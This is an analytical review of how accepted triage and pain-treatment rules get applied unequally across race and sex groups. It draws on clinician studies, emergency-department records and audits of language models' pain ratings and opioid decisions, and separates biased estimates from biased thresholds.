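# Unequal application of an accepted triage rule across patient groups

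## What it means to apply one triage rule unequally

Triage is the quick sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In a hospital emergency department, a nurse usually does it soon after a patient arrives. In intensive care, physicians do something similar when they have more patients than beds. Both follow a rule, and most people would call the usual rules fair, such as treating the worst pain first or giving the last bed to the patient with the better chance of surviving. But accepting a rule doesn't guarantee applying it equally. A nurse who sincerely believes in treating the worst pain first, or a language model that states that rule correctly when asked, may still rate a woman's pain below a man's when the facts are identical, or rate their pain the same and send only the man for immediate care.

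### Triage and its criteria

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) is a triage scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent), developed in the late 1990s by two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of emergency departments in the United States use it. The nurse works through four questions in order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, goes to level 1. A patient who is in a high-risk situation, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress goes to level 2. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the visit will take, counting all blood tests together as one and an X-ray as another. Patients who need more than one kind go to level 3, those who need one go to level 4, and those who need none go to level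 5. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs, and a reading outside the listed limits is a reason to reconsider the level.

Assigning a triage level depends largely on judgment. When a patient rates their pain at 7 out of 10 or higher, the nurse must consider level 2 but need not assign it. A patient who reports 10 out of 10 from a limb injury, with nerves and circulation intact, can wait with ice and painkillers, while severe pain from a kidney stone or a sickle cell crisis belongs at level 2. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, a large multicentre study of the scale's previous version, found mistriage in almost a third of encounters, and the scale identified only 65.9% of critically ill patients. Some of these errors are undertriage, the assignment of a less urgent level than the patient's condition warrants. Any difference between groups has to be distinguished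 from these ordinary errors.

The criterion is the quantity that is supposed to decide priority. The two that matter most here are pain severity and prognosis, meaning the chance of survival. Pain has no objective marker (Young and Matthews, 2026, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*), so a clinician has to infer it from what the patient reports and how the patient behaves. Survival can be observed, but only too late to help with the decision. Prognosis is a criterion for rationing intensive care; the ESI does not rank patients by it.

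### Estimates and thresholds

Let *x* stand for the clinical facts about a patient and *g* for the patient's group. The decision-maker forms an estimate of the criterion, *r(x, g)*, and compares it with a threshold, *t(g)*:

act if *r(x, g)* > *t(g)*

"Act" can mean assigning a bed, giving an opioid, or sending the patient to the emergency room instead of booking a clinic appointment. When the rule is applied evenly, the group *g* has no effect, so patients with the same facts get the same estimate and face the same threshold. (An exception for groups that carry medical information is discussed later.) The rule can be applied unequally without any change in its wording if the estimate *r* differs by group for patients with the same facts (an estimate gap), if the threshold *t* differs by group (a threshold gap), or both.

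Suppose an intensive care unit gives a bed to any patient whose estimated chance of survival is above 60%. Two patients, A and B, come from different groups and have the same clinical facts. Each has a true survival chance of 65%, so both should get a bed.

| | Estimate for A | Threshold for A | Estimate for B | Threshold for B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even application | 65% | 60% | 65% | 60% | Both get a bed |
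| Estimate gap | 65% | 60% | 58% | 60% | B refused |
| Threshold gap | 65% | 60% | 65% | 70% | B refused |
| Gaps that cancel | 65% | 60% | 58% | 53% | Both get a bed |

A physician with an estimate gap can truthfully say that she held every patient to the 60% threshold. With a threshold gap, she would agree that B's chance is 65% but still hesitate, ask for another test, or wait overnight. In the bottom row, she underestimates B's chance by seven points but also lowers the threshold by seven points, perhaps from a vague sense that patients like B are treated unfairly, so her decisions look correct. But B's chart still says 58%, and a colleague who doesn't lower the threshold for B may read it later.

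If estimates for B's group run *d* points below the true chance *p*, a patient from that group gets a bed when *p* − *d* > *t*, or *p* > *t* + *d*. Someone who sees only the decisions can learn the sum *t* + *d*, but not *t* or *d* separately. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this for hiring. Its employer combines a noisy test score with a belief about the average ability of the applicant's group, and hires if the resulting estimate clears a threshold. In the paper's numerical example, the employer requires a score of 6.25 from group M and 6.75 from group F. Suppose the employer sets a threshold of 6 for M and believes M averages 5. The employer could then require 6.75 from F by believing the groups equally able but setting F's threshold at 6.4, by holding both groups to 6 but believing F averages 3, or by setting F's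 threshold at 6.3 and believing F averages 4.5. Infinitely many combinations fit the same hiring record, including some in which the bias in belief and the bias in preference favor opposite groups.

Unequal application differs from two other complaints about triage. The first is that a rule openly treats groups differently. The ESI, for example, sets the limit for a worrying heart rate at 190 beats a minute for babies under one month and 100 for adults, and anyone can read and dispute that published difference. The second is that a rule is unfair in itself. A hospital that gave its beds to the highest bidders could apply that rule equally to everyone and still be unfair. Unequal application is harder to see than either, because nobody wrote down the separate standard applied to some patients, and few would defend it.

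### Patients near the threshold

Suppose the same unit's estimates for B's group all run five points low. A patient with a true chance of 90% is estimated at 85% and still gets a bed. A patient at 40% is estimated at 35% and would have been refused anyway. Only patients whose true chance lies between 60% and 65% lose a bed because of the bias. If 1,000 patients from the group are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, about 50 are affected. If 400 of them fall within those five points, 400 are affected. If nearly all are either certain to recover or beyond help, there may be none. The bias is the same in all three cases, so the size of a disparity in decisions is a poor guide to the size of the bias behind it.

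*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. Eleven models assigned one of five priority levels to fifteen pairs of call transcripts that differed in the suspect's religious appearance, gender or race. In six pairs, the group difference was close to zero because every model chose the level reserved for violence in progress, whoever the suspect was. The differences were concentrated in calls without clear signs of a threat. Constant shading that matters only near a cut-off would produce that result. So would shading that grows when the facts are thin, because a model with little other information may rely more on the description of the suspect. The priority levels alone cannot show which explanation is right, but in either case an audit that used only clear cases would have found almost no difference.

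Equal estimates do not guarantee equal treatment. Young and Matthews asked models for a pain rating and, separately, for an opioid decision. The ratings for different groups agreed to within one point on a ten-point scale. The first of their two studies detected no difference in opioid decisions, but it could not rule out differences of around 20 percentage points. A small gap in ratings can still change many decisions if the cases are close to the threshold, and the ratings would not reveal whether a model used different thresholds for different groups.

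### Calibration and the swap test

A physician's estimates are calibrated if they match outcomes within each group, so that about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk of dying do die. Checking calibration can reveal the estimate gap in the table. If physicians keep giving patients from B's group a 58% chance of survival and 65% of them survive, the records will eventually show the discrepancy. The check would not reveal the threshold gap, because a physician who correctly gives everyone a 65% chance of survival and then turns B away is perfectly calibrated.

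Checking calibration can also miss crude estimates. Suppose half of B's group have an 80% chance of survival and half have 40%, but the physician gives them all 60%. Sixty per cent survive, so the estimates are perfectly calibrated. But 60% is too low for a bed, so the unit refuses the whole group, including the half who should have been admitted. Treatment also affects outcomes, so if a patient dies because the unit refused her, the pessimistic estimate looks right. Estimates of pain can't be checked this way, because no later event shows how much it hurt.

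In a swap test, also called a counterfactual audit, the auditor changes only the patient's group, or a cue to it, and compares the decisions. The test needs no outcome data. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in language-model triage, changed the patient's gender and first name but kept the chief complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies the same. It also included versions that changed the gender but kept the name, versions that swapped the name for another from the same gender and race, and versions with neither gender nor name. Such variants help show whether gender or a particular name changes the decision.

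If swapping the cue to a patient's group changes the answer more often than repeating the exact same text does (the noise floor), the cue caused the change. This is stronger causal evidence than hospital records can provide, because patients from different groups also differ in many other ways. But a swap test does not show which of the two answers was right. The woman's level may be too low or the man's too high. The test also does not show whether the gap comes from the estimate or the threshold, since an estimate of 58% against a threshold of 60% and an estimate of 65% against a threshold of 70% both end in a refusal for B.

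The obvious remedy is to ask for the estimate as well as the decision. Bohren and colleagues show that, in their model, a researcher who knows both the decisions and the beliefs behind them can work out the thresholds, but they add that in some settings it is difficult to get people to report their beliefs reliably. The estimate a physician or model gives on request may also differ from the one used to make the decision.

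### When the group is a clinical fact

A swap test is easiest to interpret when the patient's group, *g*, adds no relevant information to the clinical presentation, *x*. That seems a safe assumption for a broken wrist, but it is false for pain low on one side of the abdomen. If the patient has ovaries, the Emergency Nurses Association tells nurses to consider ovarian torsion and ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb), and it lists a possible ectopic pregnancy as an example of a high-risk situation for level 2. A nurse who sees a woman with this pain before a man with the same pain is therefore applying the rule properly.

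*EQUITRIAGE* excludes pregnancy and testicular, ovarian, prostate and cervical complaints from its swaps, which removes patients who could not exist in the swapped version. It still includes complaints such as chest pain, where a patient's sex changes the likelihood of a diagnosis but does not determine it. The ESI handbook warns that heart trouble can present as fatigue, nausea or weakness, and tells nurses to pay close attention to female patients for this reason. Some difference in how a man and a woman with the same vague symptoms are triaged might therefore be medically justified.

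Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, think that research on language models has neglected this point. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 assume a fair model treats groups identically, a standard that a model can meet by ignoring group membership. They argue that recognizing real differences is a separate skill and that some attempts to remove bias damage it. Their test questions cover topics such as law, asylum and occupations, so they provide no direct evidence about triage, but the same reasoning applies to it.

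When two patients from different groups have the same clinical facts but get different triage levels, the difference is suspicious but doesn't prove that the rule was applied unequally. How suspicious it is depends on whether there is a medical reason for the difference and whether that reason supports its direction. The possibility of ectopic pregnancy can explain why a woman with abdominal pain gets a more urgent level than a man, but not why she gets a less urgent one or why her wrist injury is triaged differently from his.

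### Prejudice, inference and mistaken belief

Economists who study hiring and lending faced the same problem decades ago, and their terms fit *r* and *t* fairly well. Gary Becker's 1957 model describes an employer who dislikes dealing with a group and hires its members only if they are productive enough to make up for it. This prejudice, or "taste-based" discrimination, amounts to a higher threshold. Edmund Phelps (1972) described an employer who has no such dislike but sees only an imperfect signal of productivity and fills in the rest from what he knows about the group. This is statistical discrimination, and it affects the estimate. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) defines it at the individual level as drawing different inferences about the productivity of two people who have the same signal but different identities. A swap test that asks for estimates checks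 for this difference. Kenneth Arrow (1973) added that employers' expectations may themselves create the group difference, much as refusing a patient a bed can make a poor prognosis come true.

Economists have usually assumed that the beliefs behind statistical discrimination are accurate, which is why some call it "efficient". Bohren and colleagues drop this assumption. They reviewed 105 empirical papers from ten economics journals and found that fewer than 7% tested whether the beliefs were accurate. They also ran an experiment in which participants acting as employers saw profiles of workers who had answered a set of questions, and named the highest wage they would pay each one. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the Americans had done slightly (but not significantly) better. This gap would look like prejudice to anyone who assumed the employers' beliefs were accurate,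 but most of it came from mistaken beliefs. When asked, the employers said they expected Americans to do much worse, and they changed their offers accordingly when shown the true averages.

In triage terms, prejudice is a threshold gap. Accurate statistical discrimination is an estimate gap in which group membership helps predict outcomes and the decision-maker weighs it correctly, while inaccurate statistical discrimination is an estimate gap based on a false belief. Where outcome data exist, calibration helps distinguish the two kinds of statistical discrimination. Accuracy does not settle whether the practice is acceptable. If patients from B's group do worse on average, lowering the estimate for B may improve the physician's estimates overall and still deny B a bed, even though her own chance is 65%.

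An estimate gap can arise even when the doctor doesn't believe that the groups differ. *Assessing Potential Sources of Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Care*, a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's report *Unequal Treatment*, describes a white man and a Latino man, both 50, with the same symptoms. Their doctor regards them equally and starts from the same prior belief about each, but he follows the white patient's account more easily. Because he trusts the Latino patient's account less, he relies more on the prior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior severity is 4 out of 10 and both men's accounts indicate 8. If the doctor gives the white patient's account three-quarters of the weight and the Latino patient's account half, his estimates are 7 for the white patient and 6 for the Latino patient. With a threshold of 6.5 for further tests, only the white patient gets them. The effect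 can also run the other way. With a prior of 9 and accounts that indicate 5, the same weights give estimates of 6 for the white patient and 7 for the Latino patient, so only the Latino patient gets the tests.

The mapping is less clear for thresholds. The same chapter reports a survey in which 193 physicians rated 842 of their heart patients. After adjustment for income, personality and degree of illness, the physicians rated the Black patients as more likely to abuse drugs and less likely to follow medical advice. Neither belief concerns severity. A physician who holds them might agree that two patients are in equal pain and still require a higher score from one before prescribing an opioid. This is a threshold gap when measured against pain, but it may result from a belief, true or false, about the patient's behaviour. Balsa and McGuire (2003), who brought the economists' distinctions to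 the medical encounter, treat such stereotypes as a separate mechanism from prejudice and clinical uncertainty, and show that a policy's effect depends on which mechanism is operating.

If a disparity comes from clinicians guessing about patients based on their group, better information about each patient ought to shrink it. *Patient Preference and Risk Assessment in Opioid Prescribing Disparities* analyzes a randomized trial in which some clinicians received each patient's opioid risk score and treatment preference. Black patients who wanted opioids were less likely than similar White patients to leave with a prescription, and the extra information did not narrow the gap. On the analysis of Bohren and colleagues, this result would isolate a difference in thresholds only if the extra information were more of the same kind of signal clinicians already had, because they may read a new kind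 differently for each group. The trial's researchers suspect that clinicians may have been more willing to act on a reassuring risk score when the patient was White.

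## Pain ratings by clinicians and by language models

A doctor may undertreat a patient's pain because she underestimates it (an estimate gap) or because she recognizes how bad it is but still withholds treatment (a threshold gap). *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations* (Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues, 2016) begins with these two possible explanations for why Black patients in the United States receive less pain treatment than white patients. Hospital records seldom show which explanation applies, because they contain the prescription and often the patient's own pain score, but not the doctor's estimate of the pain. Hoffman and colleagues ran an experiment in which each participant both rated pain and recommended treatment.

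### The trainees and their two patients

Of the 418 medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training) who took part, the main analysis covers 222 who were white, American-born native speakers of English. They were 194 students in their first three years at a large public university and 28 residents from several sites. A separate analysis of the non-white participants found no effect of race on ratings or treatment, but it included only 106 people, from several backgrounds.

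Each trainee read two short case reports, one about a broken ankle and one about a kidney stone. One patient was Black and the other white, and both were the same sex as the trainee. Each report gave the patient's race, a first name such as Darnell or Connor, examination notes and test results. The researchers varied which patient had which complaint and which report came first. Each trainee saw each complaint in only one patient, so the comparison between Black and white patients is fair only on average across the whole sample.

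After each report, the trainee rated the patient's pain from 0 (none) to 10 (worst possible) and wrote down what pain medication to give. To decide which answers were right, the researchers showed both cases to ten experienced physicians. Nine would have prescribed a narcotic for the fracture and eight for the kidney stone. The researchers therefore counted narcotics such as morphine or hydrocodone as accurate, but not answers such as Tylenol or an ice pack.

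The trainees then rated 15 statements about biological differences between Black and white people on a six-point scale from "definitely untrue" to "definitely true". Eleven of the statements were false, for example that Black people's blood clots more quickly or that their skin is thicker. About half of the trainees marked at least one false statement as possibly, probably or definitely true. The average trainee accepted 11.55% of the false statements, or just over one of the eleven. The statement about thicker skin was accepted most often, by 42% of second-year students and 25% of residents. The statement closest to pain was that Black people's nerve endings are less sensitive, which 14% of second-year students, no third-year students and 4% of residents accepted. The belief score is therefore probably better read as a general tendency to think of Black bodies as different than as a theory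 of pain.

Across all the trainees, the ratings did not differ by the patient's race. Race affected the ratings only depending on how much trainees endorsed the false beliefs. The table compares trainees one standard deviation above the average belief score with those one standard deviation below it.

| Trainees' false beliefs | Pain rating, white minus Black patient | Accurate treatment, white minus Black patient |
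|---|---|---|
| More than average | +0.45 points | +15 percentage points |
| Fewer than average | −0.48 points | −6 percentage points (not significant) |

Trainees with more false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's and were less likely to recommend a narcotic for it. Trainees with fewer false beliefs rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher, which Hoffman and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that these trainees may have known that Black patients tend to report more pain, or may have been compensating for a disparity they had heard about.

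Surprisingly, trainees with more false beliefs gave the Black patient much the same rating as other trainees did, but gave the white patient a higher one. The gap between the two patients is real, but it is better described as crediting the white patient with more pain than as underrating the Black patient's pain. The researchers mention favouritism toward one's own group as a possible cause. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, with 92 white adults who had no medical training, people with more false beliefs gave a Black person lower ratings and a white person higher ones for mishaps such as slamming a hand in a car door.

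### Reading the two measures together

Trainees with more false beliefs rated Black patients' pain lower and treated it less accurately. The larger the gap in a trainee's ratings, the larger the gap in treatment accuracy (a correlation of 0.46). Once the researchers accounted for the rating gap, false beliefs no longer significantly predicted the treatment gap. On this evidence, the lower ratings may have been enough to produce the treatment gap, without a separate, stricter threshold for Black patients.

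That analysis tests whether false beliefs affect treatment by some route other than the rating, so it would miss a stricter threshold that trainees applied regardless of their beliefs about biology. The beliefs and ratings were not randomly assigned. Trainees also rated pain just before choosing a drug, so some may have chosen a drug to fit their rating.

The results for trainees with fewer false beliefs are harder to interpret. These trainees rated the Black patient's pain half a point higher, but were not clearly more likely to give that patient a narcotic. The half point may have made little difference because most physicians would prescribe a narcotic in both cases anyway. Or the trainees may have needed a slightly higher pain rating before treating the Black patient, which would have partly offset their higher estimate. The treatment difference was six percentage points in the Black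 patient's favour, with a standard error of six, which is too imprecise to rule out either explanation.

The rating result is also firmer than the treatment result. The link between race, belief and pain rating was statistically significant under both models that the researchers tried (*P* = 0.002 and 0.012). For treatment, *P* was 0.018 in the main analysis but 0.061 and 0.054 under two models designed for yes-or-no outcomes. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence of an estimate gap among some white trainees, weaker evidence that this gap changed what they would prescribe, and no clear evidence of a threshold gap.

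Other studies also find a racial gap in pain estimates, but don't tie it to these particular beliefs. *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012) found that both Black and white Americans tend to expect a Black person to feel less pain than a white person, as do nurses and student nurses. The last two experiments traced this assumption more to perceived status than to race itself, as if a harder life made a person tougher. Participants estimated how much pain someone would feel but made no treatment decisions. Hoffman and colleagues also cite a study of real consultations in which physicians underestimated the pain of 47% of Black patients and 33.5% of other patients, compared with the patients' own reports.

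### Pain relief for broken bones

The best-known field study, *Ethnicity as a Risk Factor for Inadequate Emergency Department Analgesia* (Todd, Samaroo and Hoffman, 1993), examined two years of records from the emergency department of the University of California, Los Angeles. (This is Jerome Hoffman, not the Kelly Hoffman of the trainee experiment.) It included patients with a single broken long bone, an injury that leaves little doubt that the patient is in pain, and excluded anyone who was drunk, confused or injured more than six hours earlier. That left 31 Hispanic and 108 non-Hispanic white patients. The Hispanic patients were 2.12 times as likely to receive no pain medication (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 3.32).

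The white patients were also more likely to speak English and to have insurance. After adjustment for several such factors, ethnicity was still the strongest predictor, with an odds ratio of 7.46. The difference in risk was less than sevenfold, because odds ratios are well above risk ratios when the outcome is common. The estimate is also imprecise, with an interval of 2.22 to 25.04, because it depends on only 31 patients. More importantly for this section, the outcome was whether patients received medication. The study found unequal treatment, but its data include no physicians' estimates of pain that could explain it.

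A year later, in *The Effect of Ethnicity on Physician Estimates of Pain Severity*, Todd, Lee and Hoffman (1994) returned to the same department and asked 207 patients with injured limbs, and the physicians who saw them, to rate the patients' pain on a visual scale in millimetres. Hispanic and white patients rated their own pain almost identically, at 39.0 and 39.8 mm. The physicians underestimated both groups' pain, with average ratings of 29.7 mm for Hispanic patients and 33.6 mm for white patients, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.23). Todd and colleagues concluded that physicians judge both groups' pain equally well and that something else must explain the treatment difference.

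The two UCLA studies together suggest, but do not establish, a threshold gap, in which physicians estimated pain equally in both groups but treated it less often in one. The studies covered different patients, and the second included injuries milder than broken long bones and did not compare treatment. The second study also found a small difference in ratings in the direction that an estimate gap would predict, and with 69 Hispanic patients, the researchers could have missed a modest gap. Physicians who knew their ratings would be compared with the patients' may also have judged more carefully than usual.

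The third study in the series, *Ethnicity and analgesic practice* (Todd, Deaton and colleagues, 2000), compared 127 Black patients with 90 white patients who had the same kind of fracture at an emergency department in Atlanta. A physician and a nurse reviewed the records with ethnic identifiers removed. Staff had recorded similar complaints of pain in both groups, but gave pain medication to 74% of the white patients and 57% of the Black patients.

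Not every hospital shows this pattern. *No racial or ethnic disparity in treatment of long bone fractures* found that 26% of white, 31% of African American and 23% of Hispanic patients received no pain medication. The interval for the relative risk had an upper limit of 1.47 for Hispanic patients, well below the 2.12 that Todd found at UCLA. The upper limit for African Americans was 2.03, so the study can't exclude a gap as large as the one in Atlanta. *Race, ethnicity, and management of pain from long bone fractures* (2008) covered two urban academic hospitals and found no association between ethnicity and pain medication, and no significant difference in dose or waiting time. The UCLA and Atlanta results seem to describe particular departments at particular times rather than a fixed national rate.

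### Women's pain in records and in experiments

The evidence on sex includes much larger samples. *Sex bias in pain management decisions* (Guzikevits and colleagues, 2024) analysed the discharge notes of 21,851 patients who came to emergency departments in the United States and Israel with pain. Women were less likely than men to be prescribed pain relief, even after adjustment for their reported pain score and many facts about the patient, physician and department. Both male and female physicians prescribed less to women. *Study finds women less likely to be prescribed pain relief than men*, a summary from King's College London, a co-author's university, adds that the gap appeared at every pain score and in every age group, for both opioids and weaker painkillers.

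Less treatment for the same recorded pain may not reflect a threshold gap here, because a pain score in a chart is normally the patient's own report. In the notation of the previous section, the report is one of the clinical facts, *x*, and the physician uses it to form her estimate, *r*. Suppose a man and a woman both report 8, and the physician believes that women exaggerate. She may privately estimate the man's pain at 8 and the woman's at 6, then apply the same rule to both. The chart would show equal pain and unequal treatment, though the only gap was in her estimates. The same caution applies to the charts in Atlanta.

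Guzikevits and colleagues have reason to suspect that women are prescribed less pain medication because clinicians rate their pain lower. Healio's *Women less likely to be prescribed pain medications* (2024) quotes their theory of a "gender-pain exaggeration bias", the belief that women overstate their pain. They also gave written cases to 109 nurses, who judged the pain of female patients to be less intense than that of male patients. This makes the explanation more likely but doesn't prove it, since physicians wrote the prescriptions.

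In the hospital data, nurses were also 10% less likely to record a pain score for a woman than for a man. If nurses tend not to ask when they think the pain is minor, the missing scores are a sign of low estimates, and any analysis of recorded scores leaves out some of the patients whom staff took least seriously.

*The gender pain gap in prehospital analgesia*, an analysis of 106,888 helicopter rescue missions, found that women received fewer and weaker painkillers than men despite similar pain assessments. Men and women had similar pain reduction after adjustment for the pain score, so the researchers attributed the inequity to decisions about starting or stepping up treatment, particularly with opioids. One possible reason they list is that clinicians may overestimate the risk of nausea or slowed breathing in women. A clinician who did so could agree that a woman's pain was 8 out of 10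 and still wait longer, or until the pain was worse, before giving her an opioid. This would be a threshold gap when measured against pain severity, though it would come from a belief about side effects.

*Time to Analgesia Provision for Abdominal Pain Presentations in the Emergency Department* found that women waited a median of 16 minutes longer than men for their first painkiller, although the two groups differed little in pain score, triage category or final diagnosis. Sex changes the likely causes of abdominal pain, so differences in the work-up might explain part of the delay, but the similar final diagnoses make this a less convincing explanation for all of it.

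How much the facts leave to interpretation seems to matter here too. *International perspective on healthcare provider gender bias in musculoskeletal pain management*, a review of research on muscle, bone and joint pain, includes six articles on how a patient's sex affects clinicians' assessment. Clinicians were more likely to see women's pain as exaggerated, psychosomatic or less severe, especially when the pain was acute and without evidence of a physical cause. One article found the reverse, with clinicians treating women's greater pain as credible.

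### GPT-4 and Gemini Pro as the trainees' twins

In March 2024, Deb and Rodman gave Hoffman's materials to OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro (*Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, 2024). For each of Hoffman's 222 trainees, they created a synthetic "twin" by putting the trainee's age, sex and year of medical training into the prompt. The model then rated the pain of the Black and the white patient and judged the 15 statements about biology. Deb and Rodman ran the prompts 25 times and compared the answers with the trainees' original ones. They did not ask the models for a treatment, so the experiment can detect an estimate gap but not a threshold gap.

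Pain ratings did not differ significantly by race. The median rating was 6 for Gemini Pro, 7 for GPT-4 and 8 for the trainees. Gemini Pro accepted 24% of the false statements on average, compared with 9% for GPT-4 and 12% for the trainees. Across all three kinds of rater, Black patients became less likely than white patients to receive a high rating as false beliefs increased (odds ratio 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.64). Deb and Rodman conclude that language models, much like people, underestimate Black patients' pain "in the presence of false beliefs".

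The evidence for that conclusion is weak. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that false beliefs made no difference to the effect of race, and the interval from 0.01 to 0.64 includes both enormous and fairly moderate effects. The estimate of 0.09 may also make the effect seem larger than it is. If the belief score runs from 0 to 1, as the percentages suggest, that estimate compares a rater who accepts none of the false statements with one who accepts all of them. Going from none to the trainees' average of 12% would give an odds ratio of about 0.75.

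The analysis also reduced the 0–10 ratings to two categories, 7 or below and above 7. With this split, a change from 7 to 8 counts but a change from 2 to 7 doesn't. The middle half of GPT-4's ratings lay between 7 and 8, so one point of random variation could move an answer from one category to the other.

The main problem is that the headline figure comes from a single statistical model fitted to human and language-model ratings together, and the human ratings are the same data in which Hoffman and colleagues had already found the pattern. Showing that GPT-4 or Gemini Pro shared it would require a term combining race, false beliefs and type of rater, which the published table lacks. The table's terms combining type of rater and false beliefs test only whether beliefs change ratings in general, regardless of the patient's race, and the one for GPT-4 has an interval from 0.00 to 1,312.63,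 which is too wide to be of much use. Deb and Rodman also compared high and low false beliefs for each type of rater separately, using the absolute difference between the Black and the white patient's ratings, and found no statistically significant differences.

Gemini Pro accepted twice as many false statements as the trainees did, yet the study detected no overall racial difference in pain ratings. A model can apparently agree with a false statement on a questionnaire without applying it to a patient, or while applying it too weakly for this study to detect. The prompt asked the model to answer as a particular student, so it is also unclear whose beliefs the questionnaire measured. Developers have since replaced both models several times, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

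### Later tests that measured the rating

Another early test that asked for a pain rating also used GPT-4 and Gemini. According to Young and Matthews, a different Young and colleagues took 40 real hospital cases of abdominal, back, head and muscle or joint pain and rewrote each for every combination of race and sex, producing 480 versions for each model. Neither race nor sex affected the pain rating, the choice of opioid or the dose. The two models differed in how severe they rated the pain and how often they chose a strong opioid. The researchers did not measure how often a model changes its answer to an identical prompt, so the smallest difference they could have detected is unknown.

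Young and Matthews's own audit, with data from November 2026, is the most extensive test so far of these questions about pain ratings. It covers 17 models in 24 configurations. Each model answered as a physician. In six short cases, including a kidney stone, a broken thigh bone and a migraine, it rated the patient's "true pain" from 0 to 10 and then chose no painkiller, a non-opioid, a weak opioid or a strong one. In 50 further cases from a public collection called Q-Pain, it rated the pain, decided whether to offer an opioid and chose a low or a high dose. Every case appeared eight times, with a patient of each combination of four races and two sexes.

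The audit tested prompts that stated the patient's race and sex against prompts that implied them through a name and, in the Q-Pain cases, pronouns. The reasoning was that developers train models to be careful about race when a prompt mentions it, so a name might bring out a bias that an explicit label suppresses. Young and Matthews predicted lower pain ratings and fewer strong opioids for patients with Black and Hispanic names.

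The language models showed almost no gap in their pain estimates between patient groups in this task. In the larger second study, none of the 1,386 comparisons between a patient and the white male reference remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In the Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. A gap of almost half a point, like the one among trainees with more false beliefs in Hoffman's experiment, would have been visible.

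The opioid results are less precise. Within single models, the few differences that remained significant after correction favoured Black patients. But the same white male reference patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses across model configurations, though these also differed in serving software and prompt format. Bias shows only in patients near the threshold, so a threshold gap would be easiest to see in configurations that chose the high dose about half the time.

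The design may also have made differences in treatment less likely. The prompt asked for the severity rating first and the painkiller second, in the same reply, so the model had already given a rating when it chose the drug. Asking for the treatment alone might produce a different answer. The proprietary models were smaller ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, not their developers' flagships. A language model helped draft the six short cases and no clinician reviewed them, although clinicians wrote and checked the Q-Pain cases. Young and Matthews did not preregister their hypotheses, and they call the analysis exploratory.

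In a pilot run, the six cases included the patient's own score, such as "Rates pain 9/10". The models anchored on that number, so the researchers replaced it with a description of behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding a limb. A model that copies the patient's score will give equal ratings to patients who report the same score, even if it might rate them differently when judging from less direct signs. In that respect it would be fairer than a nurse who discounts a woman's 8. But an auditor would learn very little from such cases about how the model rates patients who can't give a score or whose score nobody wrote down.

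### Tests that measured only the treatment

Other studies of language models, including the original Q-Pain study, report differences in treatment without severity ratings. Q-Pain tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on its cases and, according to Young and Matthews, found significant differences in treatment between groups defined by combinations of race and gender. Both models predate the training that developers now use to make models follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, so the result shows that a model can absorb such a disparity from text but does not show that current models have done so.

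More recently, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* evaluated three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, and reported that Qwen suggested lower needs for pain medication in women. This measure doesn't separate the estimate of pain from the decision to treat it. Qwen may have rated the women's pain as milder, or rated it as equal but suggested less medication for it.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and found that 22 reported some bias, but they warn that journals publish negative results less often. The review covers many tasks, from recommendation letters to radiology reports, so the count of 22 is not a reason to doubt the null results on pain ratings.

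*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to asking a model for its threshold, the pain score at which a doctor should consider opioids. In the study, 80 participants, including clinicians and engineers, tried to provoke inappropriate answers from several versions of ChatGPT. One prompt described a 64-year-old Black man who rated his pain after prostate surgery 5 out of 10, and asked what the number should be before the doctor considered opioids. GPT-3.5 listed his age and race among the factors to weigh, saying that "certain populations may have differing responses to pain and opioids". The reply treats race as a reason to change the threshold while leaving the patient's score at 5. This is a single answer from an old model, and the published example has no white patient for comparison. Repeatedly asking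 current models the same question about patients who differ only in race would directly measure the threshold, which most studies of pain treatment have had to infer.

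## Emergency nurses' triage levels and models trained on them

Hospitals seldom record what a doctor thought of a patient's pain, but most US emergency departments record an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level for nearly every patient. This gives researchers hundreds of thousands of decisions to compare. But because a level is already a decision, a gap in levels between patient groups could come from the nurses' estimates, their thresholds or both.

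### ESI levels in hospital records

In *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients*, Coggan, Bischops and colleagues (2025) studied 339,400 visits to the emergency department of a Boston children's hospital between 2019 and 2024. To compare Black and White children, they used about 300 recorded variables to estimate the probability that a visit was by a Black child, then paired visits by Black and White children with nearly equal probabilities. This makes the two groups similar on average, though the two visits in a pair may differ. For the triage comparison, the researchers left out anything the nurse couldn't have known yet, such as later vital signs. They kept insurance and home neighbourhood, assuming the nurse knew or could guess them.

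The odds of getting level 2 were 0.70 times as high for Black children as for White children (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 0.72). Among the pairs in which only one child got level 2, that child was Black in about 70 pairs for every 100 in which that child was White. Hispanic children also got level 2 less often and level 4 more often than White children, as did girls compared with boys. The researchers found no disparity at level 1.

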